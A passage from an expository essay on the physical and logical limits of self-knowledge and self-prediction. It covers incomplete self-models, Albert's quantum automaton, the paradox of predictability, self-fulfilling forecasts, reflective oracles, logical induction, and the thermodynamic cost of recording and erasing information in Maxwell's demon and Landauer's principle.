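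Their Theorem 1 depends on this shortfall. A frame that reads 8 bits cannot access all 192 bits of its own machinery, so the system cannot use that frame to determine the frame's size or how it responds to every possible input. The theorem extends this to the system's other frames, and to cases where one component observes another. A monitor receives only what crosses the boundary between itself and the component it monitors. According to their Corollary 3, adding layers cannot make the model complete, because each new layer has the same limitation.

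One of their examples is an artificial neural network in training, with a controller that switches it between processing ordinary inputs and adjusting its connections. Each unit passes its results only to later units. No component has access to the number of units, all of the connection strengths, or the function the whole network computes. The controller handles a single bit, which determines whether the network is in training. An added component could signal each switch to people outside, but this would not give the network or the controller any more access to how the network works.

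Fields and colleagues accept that a system can have and use a model of itself, but they rule out its building a complete model from its own observations or testing one by observation. Quines are therefore not a counterexample, because a programmer supplies the description they contain. It is less clear that the argument works against a system that has time to inspect itself gradually and whose design stays the same. Counting a thousand parts takes only a ten-bit number, and the system can inspect its parts in turn, using some to examine the rest and then swapping their roles. Some parts would go uninspected at any given moment, so this would not reveal the system's present state, but it might well reveal its unchanging design.

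Fields and colleagues also conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", meaning that people and other systems make up accounts of themselves. This is a stronger claim than saying self-knowledge is incomplete, because incomplete knowledge can still be accurate. For example, a car's fuel gauge gives no information about most of the car, but it can still show the fuel level correctly.

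A system might also be unable to confirm that it measures itself correctly. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* argues that an observer who perfectly detects some property of itself cannot also perfectly detect that it does so. Because this reliability is one of the observer's properties, no observer can perfectly observe its own state. Asking a better observer doesn't solve the problem, because the original observer would also have to read the answer correctly.

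Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, also starts from the boundary between an agent and its environment. The two affect each other only through "ports", which carry fewer variables than either side contains. Fagan therefore treats measurement as active coarse-graining, which groups many microstates under one lasting record, rather than as passive copying. This grouping uses physical resources. The same reasoning would apply to a monitor inside an agent, which can reach the rest of the agent only through its own ports.

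Fagan's most extreme case is an external observer who tries to record the microstate of a black hole. The calculation suggests that the observer would need so much material that, closer than about 2.52 times the black hole's radius, observer and black hole might collapse together. This is a hypothesis about black holes, not a result about self-measurement. If it is right, though, even an observer outside a system cannot always make a complete record of it.

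### What an automaton might know only about itself

In all of these arguments, being part of the system is a disadvantage. In 1983 the philosopher of physics David Albert described a quantum automaton, a measuring machine that obeys quantum mechanics, for which it seems to be an advantage. The example involves incompatible quantities, pairs such as position and momentum that, according to quantum mechanics, no one can predict with certainty at the same time. Yurov's *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata* restates Albert's construction, which works as follows for a particle whose spin can be up or down.

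1. The particle starts in a superposition of up and down, so that a measurement of its spin could give either result.
2. The automaton measures the spin and stores the result. According to the equations of quantum mechanics, particle and memory are now in a joint superposition of "spin up, memory reads up" and "spin down, memory reads down".
3. For this joint state, there is a measurement on the particle and the memory together whose result is certain. Call the quantity that it measures J. It is incompatible with the spin.
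4. The automaton measures J and stores the result in a separate part of its memory. Because the result was certain, the measurement leaves the joint state as it was.

The automaton now has entries for both the spin and J. Anyone who compares the spin entry with the particle will find that they match, and anyone who checks the entry for J will find it correct. An external observer cannot know both, because measuring the spin, or reading the automaton's entry for it, makes the result for J uncertain. Albert concluded that an automaton can predict some combinations of facts "only about itself", in the words Yurov quotes.

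The measurement of J is consistent with Breuer's rule that observers cannot measure the correlations between themselves and an outside system, because J covers the particle and the spin entry but not the part of the memory where the automaton stores J. The automaton has used one part of itself to record something about another part, and it still has no record of its whole state.

Some physicists object to any such measurement because it is self-referential. *Intelligent qubits* (2026) argues that assuming observers can measure themselves is bound to lead to paradoxes. To predict a system correctly, an observer has to take into account every measurement anyone has made on it, even without knowing the results, and the paper predicts inconsistencies when observers apply quantum mechanics to themselves. *Explaining the unobserved* replies that self-reference is irrelevant, because the question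 is what the automaton should predict about the result for J, and this question is the same whoever makes the measurement.

The philosopher Bradley Monton raises a different objection in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998). He agrees that the values of two incompatible quantities can be predicted and measured in this way, but denies that anyone could know both values at the same time. The joint superposition gives this distinction some support. The spin entry passes its test because particle and memory agree in both parts of the superposition, and this doesn't require the spin to actually be up or down. On a common reading of quantum mechanics, a quantity has a definite value only when a measurement is certain to give that value. At the end of Albert's procedure this is true of J but not of the spin, so the spin has no value for the automaton to know. Interpretations on which the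 memory does have a definite entry are more favourable to Albert, so his example does not settle the matter on its own.

If such private knowledge exists, it may be impossible to share. Fankhauser (2023), in *Epistemic Boundaries and Quantum Indeterminacy*, considers two distant observers, Alice and Bob, who each measure one of a pair of entangled particles. A third observer, Maggie, has a box that predicts Alice's results better than quantum mechanics does. Fankhauser shows that Maggie cannot have this advantage if observers can reliably tell one another what they have seen and cannot use their information to send signals faster than light. She could have it only if an "epistemic boundary" kept her from reliably telling the others what her box had shown, in which case she also could not test her predictions against their observations.

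## Whether a system can predict itself

Breuer's theorem compares the possible states of a system at a single moment, so it doesn't limit forecasts. Someone who sets an alarm for seven knows it will ring then without knowing the state of every part of the clock. Self-prediction is difficult because the prediction is one of the causes of what happens next. A dieter who predicts that they will take a second slice of cake may refuse it because of that prediction.

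Philosophers call the sharpest form of this difficulty the paradox of predictability. Takács illustrates it in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* with a computer and a box that has a red lamp and a blue lamp. The box will light one of the lamps at noon, and at 11:59 the computer must predict which one by pressing a red or a blue button. The world is deterministic, and the computer has all the laws of physics, a complete description of the box and unlimited computing power. However, a circuit in the box detects which button was pressed and lights the other lamp.

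Let P be the forecast and A the box's action, with 1 for red and 0 for blue. A correct forecast requires P = A, and the circuit makes A = not-P. A correct forecast would therefore have to satisfy P = not-P, but neither 0 nor 1 does.

Takács argues that the computer and the box, though separate objects, count as one system once the forecast affects the box. To forecast the lamp, the computer has to forecast which button it will press. A person determined to do the opposite of whatever they expect to do plays the roles of both computer and box, without needing a button.

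### How the argument developed

The philosopher Karl Popper started the debate in 1950 with an article on indeterminism in classical physics. He considered predicting machines that are physical objects in the world they predict. One of his arguments is that a machine's information about its own present state would have to include a description of that same information, which is the same regress as with the map and the catalogue. *How do life, economy and other complex systems escape the heat death?* (2014) restates this argument. Popper concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic in a sense.

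Another of Popper's arguments uses Gödel's theorem that a consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He imagined asking a machine to predict whether it could later answer a question about the consistency of the information it would have at that time. Since the machine cannot settle the mathematical question, he argued, it cannot make the prediction either. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that a machine need not consider such a question. A better machine, they say, would respond to every mathematical question with an error message and could easily predict this response. They set aside Popper's other arguments because these concern how much information a predictor can hold, and they want a case that defeats every predictor, however much it can store or calculate. The box with two lamps is such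 a case. An error message does not help there, because a computer that presses neither button has made no forecast.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, applied Popper's point to everyday choices. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagines an observer who knows the complete state of your brain and predicts whether you will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. If your brain is deterministic and the observer keeps quiet, the prediction can be perfect. If the observer shows it to you, seeing it changes the brain state on which it was based. An observer who adjusts the prediction for this change must then adjust for the effect of showing you the new prediction, and so on without end. A sneeze that is well under way, by contrast, will come whether or not anyone announces it. MacKay proposed this as the difference between voluntary and involuntary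 actions, and thought it made free choice compatible with a fully deterministic brain.

He also argued that statements about a person's future choice can be true for onlookers without being true for the person. Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth implausible. It requires a true prediction to stay true whether or not the person hears and believes it, even though the choice depends partly on whether they hear it. If an observer silently writes down "prunes" and you eat the prunes, the note was correct, even if you might have chosen porridge after reading it.

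The American philosopher Michael Scriven tried to do without the announcement in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He calls a person contrapredictive if surprising the predictor matters more to them than the choice itself. A diner who values soup at £5 and salad at £3 is contrapredictive if surprising the predictor is worth more than £2 to them. Scriven also assumes that the diner knows the predictor's information and has time to work out everything it implies. If the information implied that the diner would order soup, the diner would work this out and order salad. Scriven concludes that the information either implies something false or implies nothing about the order.

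The diner could also toss a coin, but the order would then be only as unpredictable as the coin, and Scriven wanted a stronger result. A bystander who knows more than the diner may still predict the order, but not if the diner has the same information and wants to defeat the bystander too. Scriven notes that with n dishes on the menu, a diner can defeat at most n − 1 predictors. He compares this with Gödel's theorem, in which every addition to the rules leaves some new statement unprovable. He concludes that determinism is false if it means that anyone with enough information could infer every event in advance.

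In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson argue that this proof tacitly assumes that the predictor and the diner can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the diner will calculate, and the diner has to repeat the predictor's work. If each needed an hour more than the other, they couldn't both have enough time, and whoever had more would win. For every predictor there may be a diner who can defeat it, but that doesn't show, as Scriven wanted, that a single diner could defeat every predictor. Giving the diner unlimited time doesn't help either, because if the predictor also had unlimited time, both might calculate forever.

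This objection works against Scriven's diner, who has to calculate the forecast, but not against the box, which only has to detect it. Lewis and Richardson accept that a person can defy an announced forecast. Rummens and Cuypers point out that a faster computer has no advantage if it must press its button at 11:59 and the circuit needs only a moment to react. The computer could succeed by waiting until the circuit had no time left, but a forecast made that late is hardly a prediction.

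In 1970 P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans gave a version of the puzzle without a human being, in which a computer is programmed to output 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1. They also wrote the problem as an equation with the prediction on both sides. Rummens and Cuypers build on this equation, but think Landsberg and Evans obscured how general it is by referring to the brain state of the person whose action is predicted.

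### Predicting from outside and from inside

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish embedded prediction from external prediction, by an observer outside the universe. In a deterministic universe the initial state U₀ and the laws fix both the forecast and the action:

P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀).

An external observer makes a further prediction, P\*, which is correct if P\* = A. Since P\* is not an event in the universe, nothing prevents it from having the right value. An embedded predictor is correct if P = A, but it cannot adjust either value because the universe has already fixed both. They may be equal, but determinism does not guarantee it.

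Suppose that the computer presses the blue button whenever it can find no correct forecast. Both an external observer and the computer itself can then work out that the computer will press blue and that the red lamp will light. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that the computer could even store the correct forecast, "red", in its memory, but pressing the red button would make that forecast false. The paradox therefore limits what the computer can announce more than what it can know. For the paradox to limit knowledge, the circuit would have to respond to the computer's memory instead of its buttons. Self-prediction can easily work this way, since the part of a person that acts usually has access to what the person expects.

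Rummens and Cuypers use the same distinction to correct Scriven. His argument shows that the predictor can't infer the diner's order without changing it, but the information about the diner and the predictor may well still imply what the diner will order. They also consider a diner who tries to defy an external observer. The external prediction isn't an event the diner could detect, and it always matches what the diner does, so to defy it the diner would have to order something other than what the diner orders.

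The problem arises when the action depends on the forecast, so that A = f(P) for some rule f. A correct forecast then has to satisfy

P = f(P).

A solution of this equation is called a fixed point, because the rule f leaves it unchanged. The box's rule is "not", which has no fixed point. A box that always lights the lamp the computer names has the rule f(P) = P, so every forecast about it is correct.

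A simple count suggests that this equation usually has a solution if every rule is equally likely, although Rummens and Cuypers regard solvable cases as exceptions. With two lamps there are four possible rules: always light red, always light blue, follow the forecast, or oppose it. Only the last has no fixed point, and so no solution. With three lamps there are 27 rules, and 8 of them have no fixed point. As the number of lamps grows, the share without one approaches 37 per cent. *Fixed points and free will* points out that at least one rule without a fixed point exists whenever there are two or more options, so a predictor can never be sure of a solution.

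Many systems also do not respond noticeably to forecasts. An astronomer's computer exerts a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but one far too weak to spoil a calculation of the planet's orbit. In such cases f is practically constant, and the forecaster can ignore the effect. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) makes a related criticism of Popper and Wolpert, that definitions of prediction that place the predictor inside the world it predicts are better suited to the predictability of the world as a whole than to that of a particular process.

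The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that someone might read a complete and accurate book of their own life, including their future. Rummens and Cuypers accept that this is possible. It would take an extraordinary coincidence, because at every point where reading the book affects what the reader does, the equation would need a solution, meaning a prediction that stays true after the reader has read it.

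### What the paradox implies about determinism

If the past and the laws determine which lamp will light, a computer that knew both should be able to calculate the answer and press the right button. Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that nothing inside the universe can know enough of the past to do this.

In Newton's physics, no list of past events determines by itself what happens next, because an object not on the list could always exert a force on the lamps. The list determines the future only when combined with the fact that it is complete. Ismael argues that an observer inside the universe could collect facts forever without ever being in a position to know that these were all the facts.

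Special relativity makes the gap easier to see, because what happens at noon can depend on events whose light has not yet reached the computer at 11:59. In the same way, the woman's decision to stay outdoors depended on starlight that was still on its way a month earlier. Ismael adds that under relativity there is no objective sense in which such distant events have already happened, so full information about them is in effect information from the future.

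In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, the philosopher Chris Dorst objects that it doesn't matter whether the computer knows that its list is complete. If the list is complete and the computer only guesses that it is, the computer still has everything it needs to calculate which lamp will light, and the paradox returns. Dorst also imagines a universe made of a finite grid of cells with clearly marked edges. An inhabitant could visit every cell and piece together the universe's whole state at some past time. They might not be certain that nothing lay beyond the edges, but their list could still be complete.

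The box itself gives a further reason for doubt, because an electrician who has seen the wiring and knows which button the computer will press can predict the lamp with near certainty, without knowing the state of the whole universe. Distant objects could in principle affect the lamp, but that isn't why the computer fails. Another part of Ismael's diagnosis, which Ismael calls interference, fits the box better. Every chain of causes that leads to the lamp passes through the computer's own forecast, so the computer can't use its other information to get around it. Interference hardly matters for predicting the tides in New Zealand, but it matters a great deal in social life, where people respond to what others expect of them.

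Interference can also help a predictor. For example, a device will answer the question "Is your lamp lit?" correctly whichever answer it gives. Ismael points out that a device is free to choose its answer to such a question, since no evidence could show that it should have chosen another.

Dorst's own explanation relies on Humeanism (named after the philosopher David Hume), the view that the laws of nature are summaries of all the events that ever happen. The failure of the computer's forecast is one of those events, so if the computer had the right data and calculated correctly, what it took to be the laws cannot have been the true summary. Dorst admits that this explanation works only if there are no facts about the future yet, which is a large assumption.

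The paradox may need no explanation. Dorst credits Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joaquin with making a compelling case for this view in 2021. A perfect predictor that announces its forecast to a working box of this kind is logically impossible, like the barber in the village with two rules, and nobody looks for a law of nature that prevents the barber from existing. If this is right, we can't conclude anything about determinism from the paradox. The box supports this conclusion, because it would also make every announced forecast false in a world governed partly by chance, even the forecast of a prophet who could see the future.

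Takács disagrees and holds that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism", the thesis that a predictor who is a physical part of the world could in principle calculate every event in advance. The paradox does refute that thesis if every prediction has to be announced, but it doesn't refute determinism in the more usual sense, which doesn't require that anyone can predict what happens. Victor Gijsbers, whom Takács follows, traces every version of the paradox to the halting problem, Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Rummens replies that some versions involve nothing undecidable. One is the version with the computer and the box, where anyone who knows the computer's rule for hopeless cases can work out exactly what will happen.

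### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

MacKay thought that an observer who tried to allow for the effects of a forecast would never finish. This is true of some forecasts but not of others. Suppose that a newspaper publishes a forecast p of the share of voters who will turn out. If people expect a high turnout, some of them decide that their own vote matters less and stay at home. Let the actual turnout be

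f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

If the newspaper publishes nothing that affects voters, 80 per cent will vote. If it publishes a forecast of 80 per cent, only 40 per cent will vote. A forecast of 40 per cent would lead to a turnout of 60, and 60 would lead to 50. Further corrections give 55, 52.5 and 53.75, and the error halves each time. The newspaper can skip these corrections by solving p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. If it publishes 53.3 per cent, about 53.3 per cent will vote.

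Two articles published in 1954 showed that a public forecast can be correct even when it affects the outcome. Herbert Simon studied elections in which a published poll draws voters to either the leading candidate or the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied public forecasts of quantities such as prices. All three assumed that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Under this assumption, if a forecaster could correctly predict in private the outcome of publishing each possible forecast, at least one of those forecasts would be correct when published.

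For a single percentage, the proof is short. The difference between the outcome and the forecast, f(p) − p, cannot be negative at p = 0, because no outcome is below 0, and cannot be positive at p = 1, because no outcome is above 1. A continuous quantity cannot change sign without passing through zero, so the difference is zero at some p, where the outcome equals the forecast. In the turnout example, the difference falls from 0.8 to −0.7 and is zero at 0.53. For several quantities at once, the proof uses a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which guarantees a fixed point under similar conditions.

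The result shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. To find it, the newspaper has to know how its readers will respond, and the earlier corrections converge only because turnout changes by less than the forecast does. There may also be several correct forecasts. If voters favor whichever candidate is ahead in the polls, a forecast of victory for either one could come true, and the forecaster's choice between them would help decide the election.

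Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose that voters respond only to who the newspaper expects to win. If the newspaper forecasts more than 50 per cent for a candidate, the candidate gets 45 per cent, and otherwise the candidate gets 55. As with the box with two lamps, no forecast is correct, because the result jumps from 55 to 45 without ever equalling the forecast.

Engineers routinely account for the effects of their own predictions. Wolpert quotes an earlier claim that a prediction about a person's future cannot account for the effect of that person's learning it, and replies that adaptive control theory and Bellman's equations refute that claim. Control theory is the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems such as aircraft and chemical plants working as intended. Bellman's equations are a method for choosing a series of actions when each one affects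 the situation in which the next is chosen. For example, a heating controller can forecast a room's temperature for the next few hours while accounting for the heating it will turn on because of that forecast. It solves for the forecast and the heating together, just as the newspaper solves for p.

Wolpert's reply shows that MacKay's endless regress fails as a general argument. The computer still has no correct button to press, and Wolpert doesn't suggest otherwise. His own theorem about inference devices relies on a question for which P = f(P) has no solution.

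### Answers in probabilities

Scriven pointed out that a contrapredictive person can falsify statistical forecasts as easily as definite ones. The same applies if the computer displays a probability for each lamp, such as 50 per cent. If the box can read the percentages, its designer can make it light the red lamp whenever the forecast for red is below 50 per cent and the blue lamp otherwise. The chance of red is then either 1 or 0, and never equals the forecast. The obstacle is the same as in the election, because the chance of red jumps when the forecast reaches 50 per cent.

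Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano removed the jump in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary component that a program can consult for answers that may be impossible for any program to calculate. Their oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than q?", where M may itself consult the oracle. It follows these rules for a program that is certain to stop:

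- If the probability is greater than q, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than q, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly q, it may choose its answer at random, with whatever odds are needed.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the answer should have been yes. The contradiction disappears if the oracle answers yes half the time, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

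Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a theorem related to Brouwer's to prove that a single oracle can satisfy these rules for all programs at once, including programs that may never stop, for which the rules allow it more freedom. They wanted the oracle for game theory, where players have to reason about each other's reasoning, as Scriven's diner and predictor do. If there are two equally good dishes, the diner wins by avoiding the predicted one and the predictor wins by naming the right one, so the stable solution is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Neither has to finish simulating the other, so they avoid the difficulty that Lewis and Richardson found.

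The contrary program outputs 0 whenever the oracle answers yes and 1 whenever it answers no, so the oracle still cannot predict the program's output. It does give a consistent account of the odds, but only because the program has no access to the oracle's random choice before it is made. No ordinary program could fully replace the oracle, which must also answer questions that no program can.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method that an ordinary program can carry out, though extremely slowly. A program using this method, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own calculations, and revises them every day. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, so a bet on a statement with a probability of 0.8 costs 80 pence and pays £1 if the statement is true. The method sets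 the prices so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

A statement can be defined to be true exactly when the inductor's probability for it today is below 0.8. If the probability is 0.7, the statement is true, and a trader who buys it at 70 pence makes a profit. If the probability is 0.9, the statement is false, and a trader profits by selling it. If the inductor kept making either mistake on such statements, traders could make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's probabilities for these statements approach 0.8 over time.

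The inductor knows its probability to within a small margin that shrinks over time, but never precisely enough on the day to tell which side of 0.8 it lies on. It gives the claim "my probability is below 0.8" a probability of about 0.8, which is consistent with the original statement. Someone who could read its probability to the last digit would know at once whether the claim was true. If the inductor could do the same, the contradiction would return, because a probability that it knew to be exactly 0.8 would make the statement certainly false. Limited precision prevents the contradiction here, as randomness does in the oracle.

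Both methods give a system consistent beliefs about itself, even in cases designed to prevent this, by making its beliefs in those cases uncertain. Similarly, a person who has resolved to defy their own expectations would believe that they might choose either option.

### Whether deciding is the fastest way to find out

In *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012), the physicist Seth Lloyd argues that a decider cannot, in general, foresee its decisions any faster than by working through them, even if it isn't trying to defy its own expectations. His argument applies to any decider that works by calculation, whether or not it is deterministic, and uses a result from computer science about how much can be calculated in a limited time.

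Suppose a forecasting program takes the description of any decider, works out its decision, and is never wrong. A decider D has one hour to choose between yes and no. By Kleene's theorem, D can contain a full description of itself. D runs the forecasting program on this description for up to 59 minutes. If the program forecasts yes, D chooses no, and if it forecasts no, D chooses yes. If the program has made no forecast by then, D chooses yes.

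Since the program is never wrong, it cannot have produced a forecast within the 59 minutes, because D would have made that forecast wrong. This leaves hardly any time for a forecast before D decides. The minutes stand for steps of calculation, so a cleverer program cannot escape the argument by finding shortcuts, because any shortcut it found for D would give a wrong forecast.

Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free. They know they have to think a decision through to find out what it will be, which would be true even in a deterministic world. MacKay had attributed this feeling to people's ability to defy a forecast. Lloyd's deciders need no wish to defy anyone, although the decider in the proof does defy its forecast. The proof establishes only that some decisions cannot be foreseen more quickly than by thinking them through. Someone who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years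 can foresee tomorrow's order in a second. The theorem does not establish how many human decisions lack such a shortcut, which is an empirical question.

In the argument, the forecaster also works at the same speed as the decider. A bystander with a copy of D and a computer a hundred times as fast could simulate D's hour of deciding in 36 seconds. As long as D didn't find out, the bystander would know the decision almost an hour before D did.

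## What entropy adds: the physical cost of detailed knowledge

To predict D's decision, a bystander needs a copy of D's program and data, which fits on an ordinary disk. Recording a physical object's microstate would take far more storage, and entropy measures how much more. Entropy also determines the minimum energy an observer must use to make such a record and later erase it.

### The microstate of a gram of water

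The figure of 4 × 10²³ bits for the microstate of a gram of water comes from standard chemical tables, which give liquid water an entropy of 69.95 joules per kelvin for each mole at 25 °C. A mole of water weighs 18.02 grams, so one gram has an entropy of about 3.9 joules per kelvin. Bédard, Berthelette and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature as Joules per Bit*, calculate that 10²⁴ bits correspond to about 9.57 joules per kelvin. In bits, the gram's entropy is therefore

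(3.9 / 9.57) × 10²⁴ ≈ 4 × 10²³ bits,

or about twelve yes-or-no answers for each molecule. A gas needs more because its atoms have more room. For a mole of helium at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, Bédard and colleagues arrive at 1.3 × 10²⁵ bits, which is about 22 for each atom. These numbers are finite only because quantum mechanics limits how many distinct states the particles can have. In classical physics, the exact position of even one particle could take endlessly many digits to write down.

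How much a human brain can store is uncertain. It has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. If each stored ten bits, which is a generous guess, the brain would hold 10¹⁵ bits, and a record of the gram of water would take about 400 million brains. A data centre with a million disks of 30 terabytes each would hold 2.4 × 10²⁰ bits, so the record would fill about 1,700 such centres.

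### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

Detailed knowledge of molecules seems to offer a way around the second law of thermodynamics. This law implies that no engine running in cycles can take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into work. In an 1867 letter, the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a being, now called Maxwell's demon, that could get around the law by observing molecules one at a time.

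The demon watches a gas in a box with a wall across the middle, and works a weightless shutter over a small hole in the wall. It opens the shutter when a fast molecule approaches from the right or a slow one from the left, and otherwise keeps it closed. The left side gets hotter and the right side colder, although the demon does no work on the gas. An ordinary engine could then run on the temperature difference. Maxwell wrote in the letter that people can't do this because of "not being clever enough" (quoted in Kastner, 2025, *Maxwell's Demon*).

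A simple mechanism cannot take the demon's place. In 1914 the physicist Marian Smoluchowski considered a trapdoor with a weak spring, which molecules could push open from one side only. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* explains that the molecules' collisions with the door would make the spring vibrate until the door flapped at random and let molecules through in both directions. Smoluchowski left open whether an intelligent being could do better.

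In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced this question to one molecule and one bit with his engine, which Sagawa and Ueda (2012) review in *Information Thermodynamics*.

1. A box contains a single molecule. The surroundings, at temperature T, keep it moving at random.
2. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box. The molecule is now in the left half or the right half, with equal odds.
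3. The demon finds out which half it is in, and so gains one bit of information.
4. The demon connects a weight to the partition, on the side where the molecule's impacts will lift it. The molecule pushes the partition slowly to the far end of the empty half.
5. The demon takes the partition out, and the box is as it was at the start.

A molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, so it does kT ln 2 of work as the volume doubles, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. All of this energy comes from heat in the surroundings, and the demon can repeat the cycle as often as it likes. One bit of knowledge therefore seems to let the demon extract kT ln 2 of work.

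Szilard assumed that the second law holds and concluded that the demon must increase entropy somewhere to gain its knowledge, apparently when it measures. The physicists Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor later gave the example of a demon that looks for the molecule with a lamp. The demon has to distinguish the lamp's light from the faint thermal glow that fills the box. This takes a photon with much more energy than kT, so looking uses more energy than the engine can produce as work.

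### Why erasure costs energy

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, identified a different energy requirement in 1961. While studying computers, he noticed that some operations turn two different logical states into one. For example, resetting a bit to 0 regardless of its value loses the original, whereas swapping 0 and 1 loses nothing, because the original can be worked out from the result.

A one-molecule box can serve as the bit, with the molecule on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To reset it, an operator removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston from the right-hand end to the middle. The molecule exerts the same pressure on the piston as in Szilard's engine, so the work is again kT ln 2, and all of it passes into the surroundings as heat. Under Landauer's bound, no method of resetting a bit can release less heat than this.

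The simplest argument for the bound counts possible states. In mechanics, two different microstates of an isolated system never develop into the same one. If a reset halves the number of states the memory could be in, the number of states the surroundings could be in must double. For large surroundings at temperature T, this means absorbing kT ln 2 of heat. An operator could destroy the old bit without heating the surroundings by removing the partition, waiting and putting it back, but that would leave the memory in a random state instead of at 0.

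A measurement doesn't have to turn two states into one. Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett argued in 1982 that a memory which starts at 0 can copy a bit without losing information. If the bit is 0, the pair (memory, bit) stays at (0, 0), and if it is 1, the pair goes from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The results differ, so the earlier state can be worked out from either one. Bennett also described a small magnet that could record the molecule's position in this way, producing as little heat as one likes if the process is slow enough. The heat in Brillouin's example comes from using light.

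On this account, the demon can measure without expending work and then extract kT ln 2 of work from the engine, but its memory still records "left" or "right". It has to reset the memory before it can measure again, and the reset takes at least as much work as the demon extracted.

In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett argues that the demon cannot avoid this by using its knowledge of its own memory. He is replying to the philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton, who proposed a demon that runs one program after finding the molecule on the left and another after finding it on the right. The second program ends by switching the memory from "right" to "left", the standard starting state. This seems to require no erasure, because the demon already knows what the memory contains. But Bennett points out that both programs have to return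 to the same first instruction. At that point nothing in the machine shows which program it has just run, so two states have become one, which releases as much heat as an erasure.

Bennett also points out that a machine can clear a record without dissipating energy if it has a second copy to compare it with. It subtracts one copy from the other, which leaves 0, and it can undo this step by adding the copy back. But the remaining copy still has to be cleared, and clearing it dissipates as much energy as clearing a single record would have, so the demon gains nothing by keeping records of its own records.

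For the gram of water, the minimum cost of erasing the record is

4 × 10²³ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 1.2 kilojoules.

This equals the water's entropy multiplied by its temperature, and is only enough energy to heat less than four grams of water from room temperature to boiling point. Keeping the record up to date would take more energy, because water molecules change neighbours within picoseconds. An observer who made a new record every nanosecond and erased the previous one would give off at least 1.2 × 10¹² watts of heat, equal to the output of more than a thousand large power stations. Calculating each new state from the last would avoid this heat, but only as long as nothing outside the record disturbed the water.

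The physicist Ian Ford finds it unsatisfactory that the demon makes up for the entropy it removes only when it erases its memory. In *Maxwell's demon and the management of ignorance in stochastic thermodynamics* (2015), he imagines replacing each used demon with a new one. If nobody ever resets the used demons, heat turns into work indefinitely, on what Ford calls a perpetual loan from the "Bank of Negative Entropy". One reply is that blank memory is itself a resource, which a demon uses up with every bit it learns, much as an engine that runs on temperature differences uses up a supply of ice.

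### How learning fills the memory

The physicist Wojciech Zurek put what an observer doesn't know and what it has recorded into a single sum. He introduced this quantity, physical entropy, in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy* (1989):

Z = H + K.

H is the Shannon entropy, which measures the information the observer still lacks. K is the algorithmic information in the observer's records, the length of the shortest program that produces them. In Szilard's engine, the measurement reduces H from 1 bit to zero and raises K from practically zero to about 1 bit. An observer who recorded the whole microstate of the gram of water would reduce H from 4 × 10²³ bits to zero and raise K by about as much.

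This exchange holds only on average. An unusually orderly microstate has a short description, and an observer that happens to find one gains more than it has to store. Such cases are too rare to matter, because no method of recording can use fewer bits on average than the Shannon entropy of the possible results. Good compression brings the average to within one bit of this limit.

A cleverer demon might keep only the lucky results. Zurek examines this strategy in *Algorithmic Randomness, Physical Entropy, Measurements, and the Demon of Choice*. Suppose the partition closes off one eighth of the box. If the molecule is in the small part, it can expand to eight times its volume and do three units of work, where a unit is kT ln 2. Erasing the record takes one unit, which leaves a net gain of two. If the molecule is in the large part, it can do only 0.19 units of work, so the demon loses 0.81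 after erasure. This happens seven times in eight, so the demon loses 0.46 units per cycle on average.

Since measurement is reversible, the demon could try to undo each disappointing measurement instead of using work to erase the result. Its memory would then be blank again, but the molecule would still be in the large part of the box, so the demon would measure again, get the same result, undo it and repeat this forever. It could escape this loop by removing the partition first. But the molecule would then spread through the whole box, the record would no longer match the molecule's position, and the demon could only erase it. Saving up many results and compressing them reduces the work of erasure, because a list of mostly "large part" results needs only 0.54 bits per measurement. But erasing 0.54 bits takes 0.54 units of work, which is also the average work the demon extracts per cycle,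 so it gains no net work.

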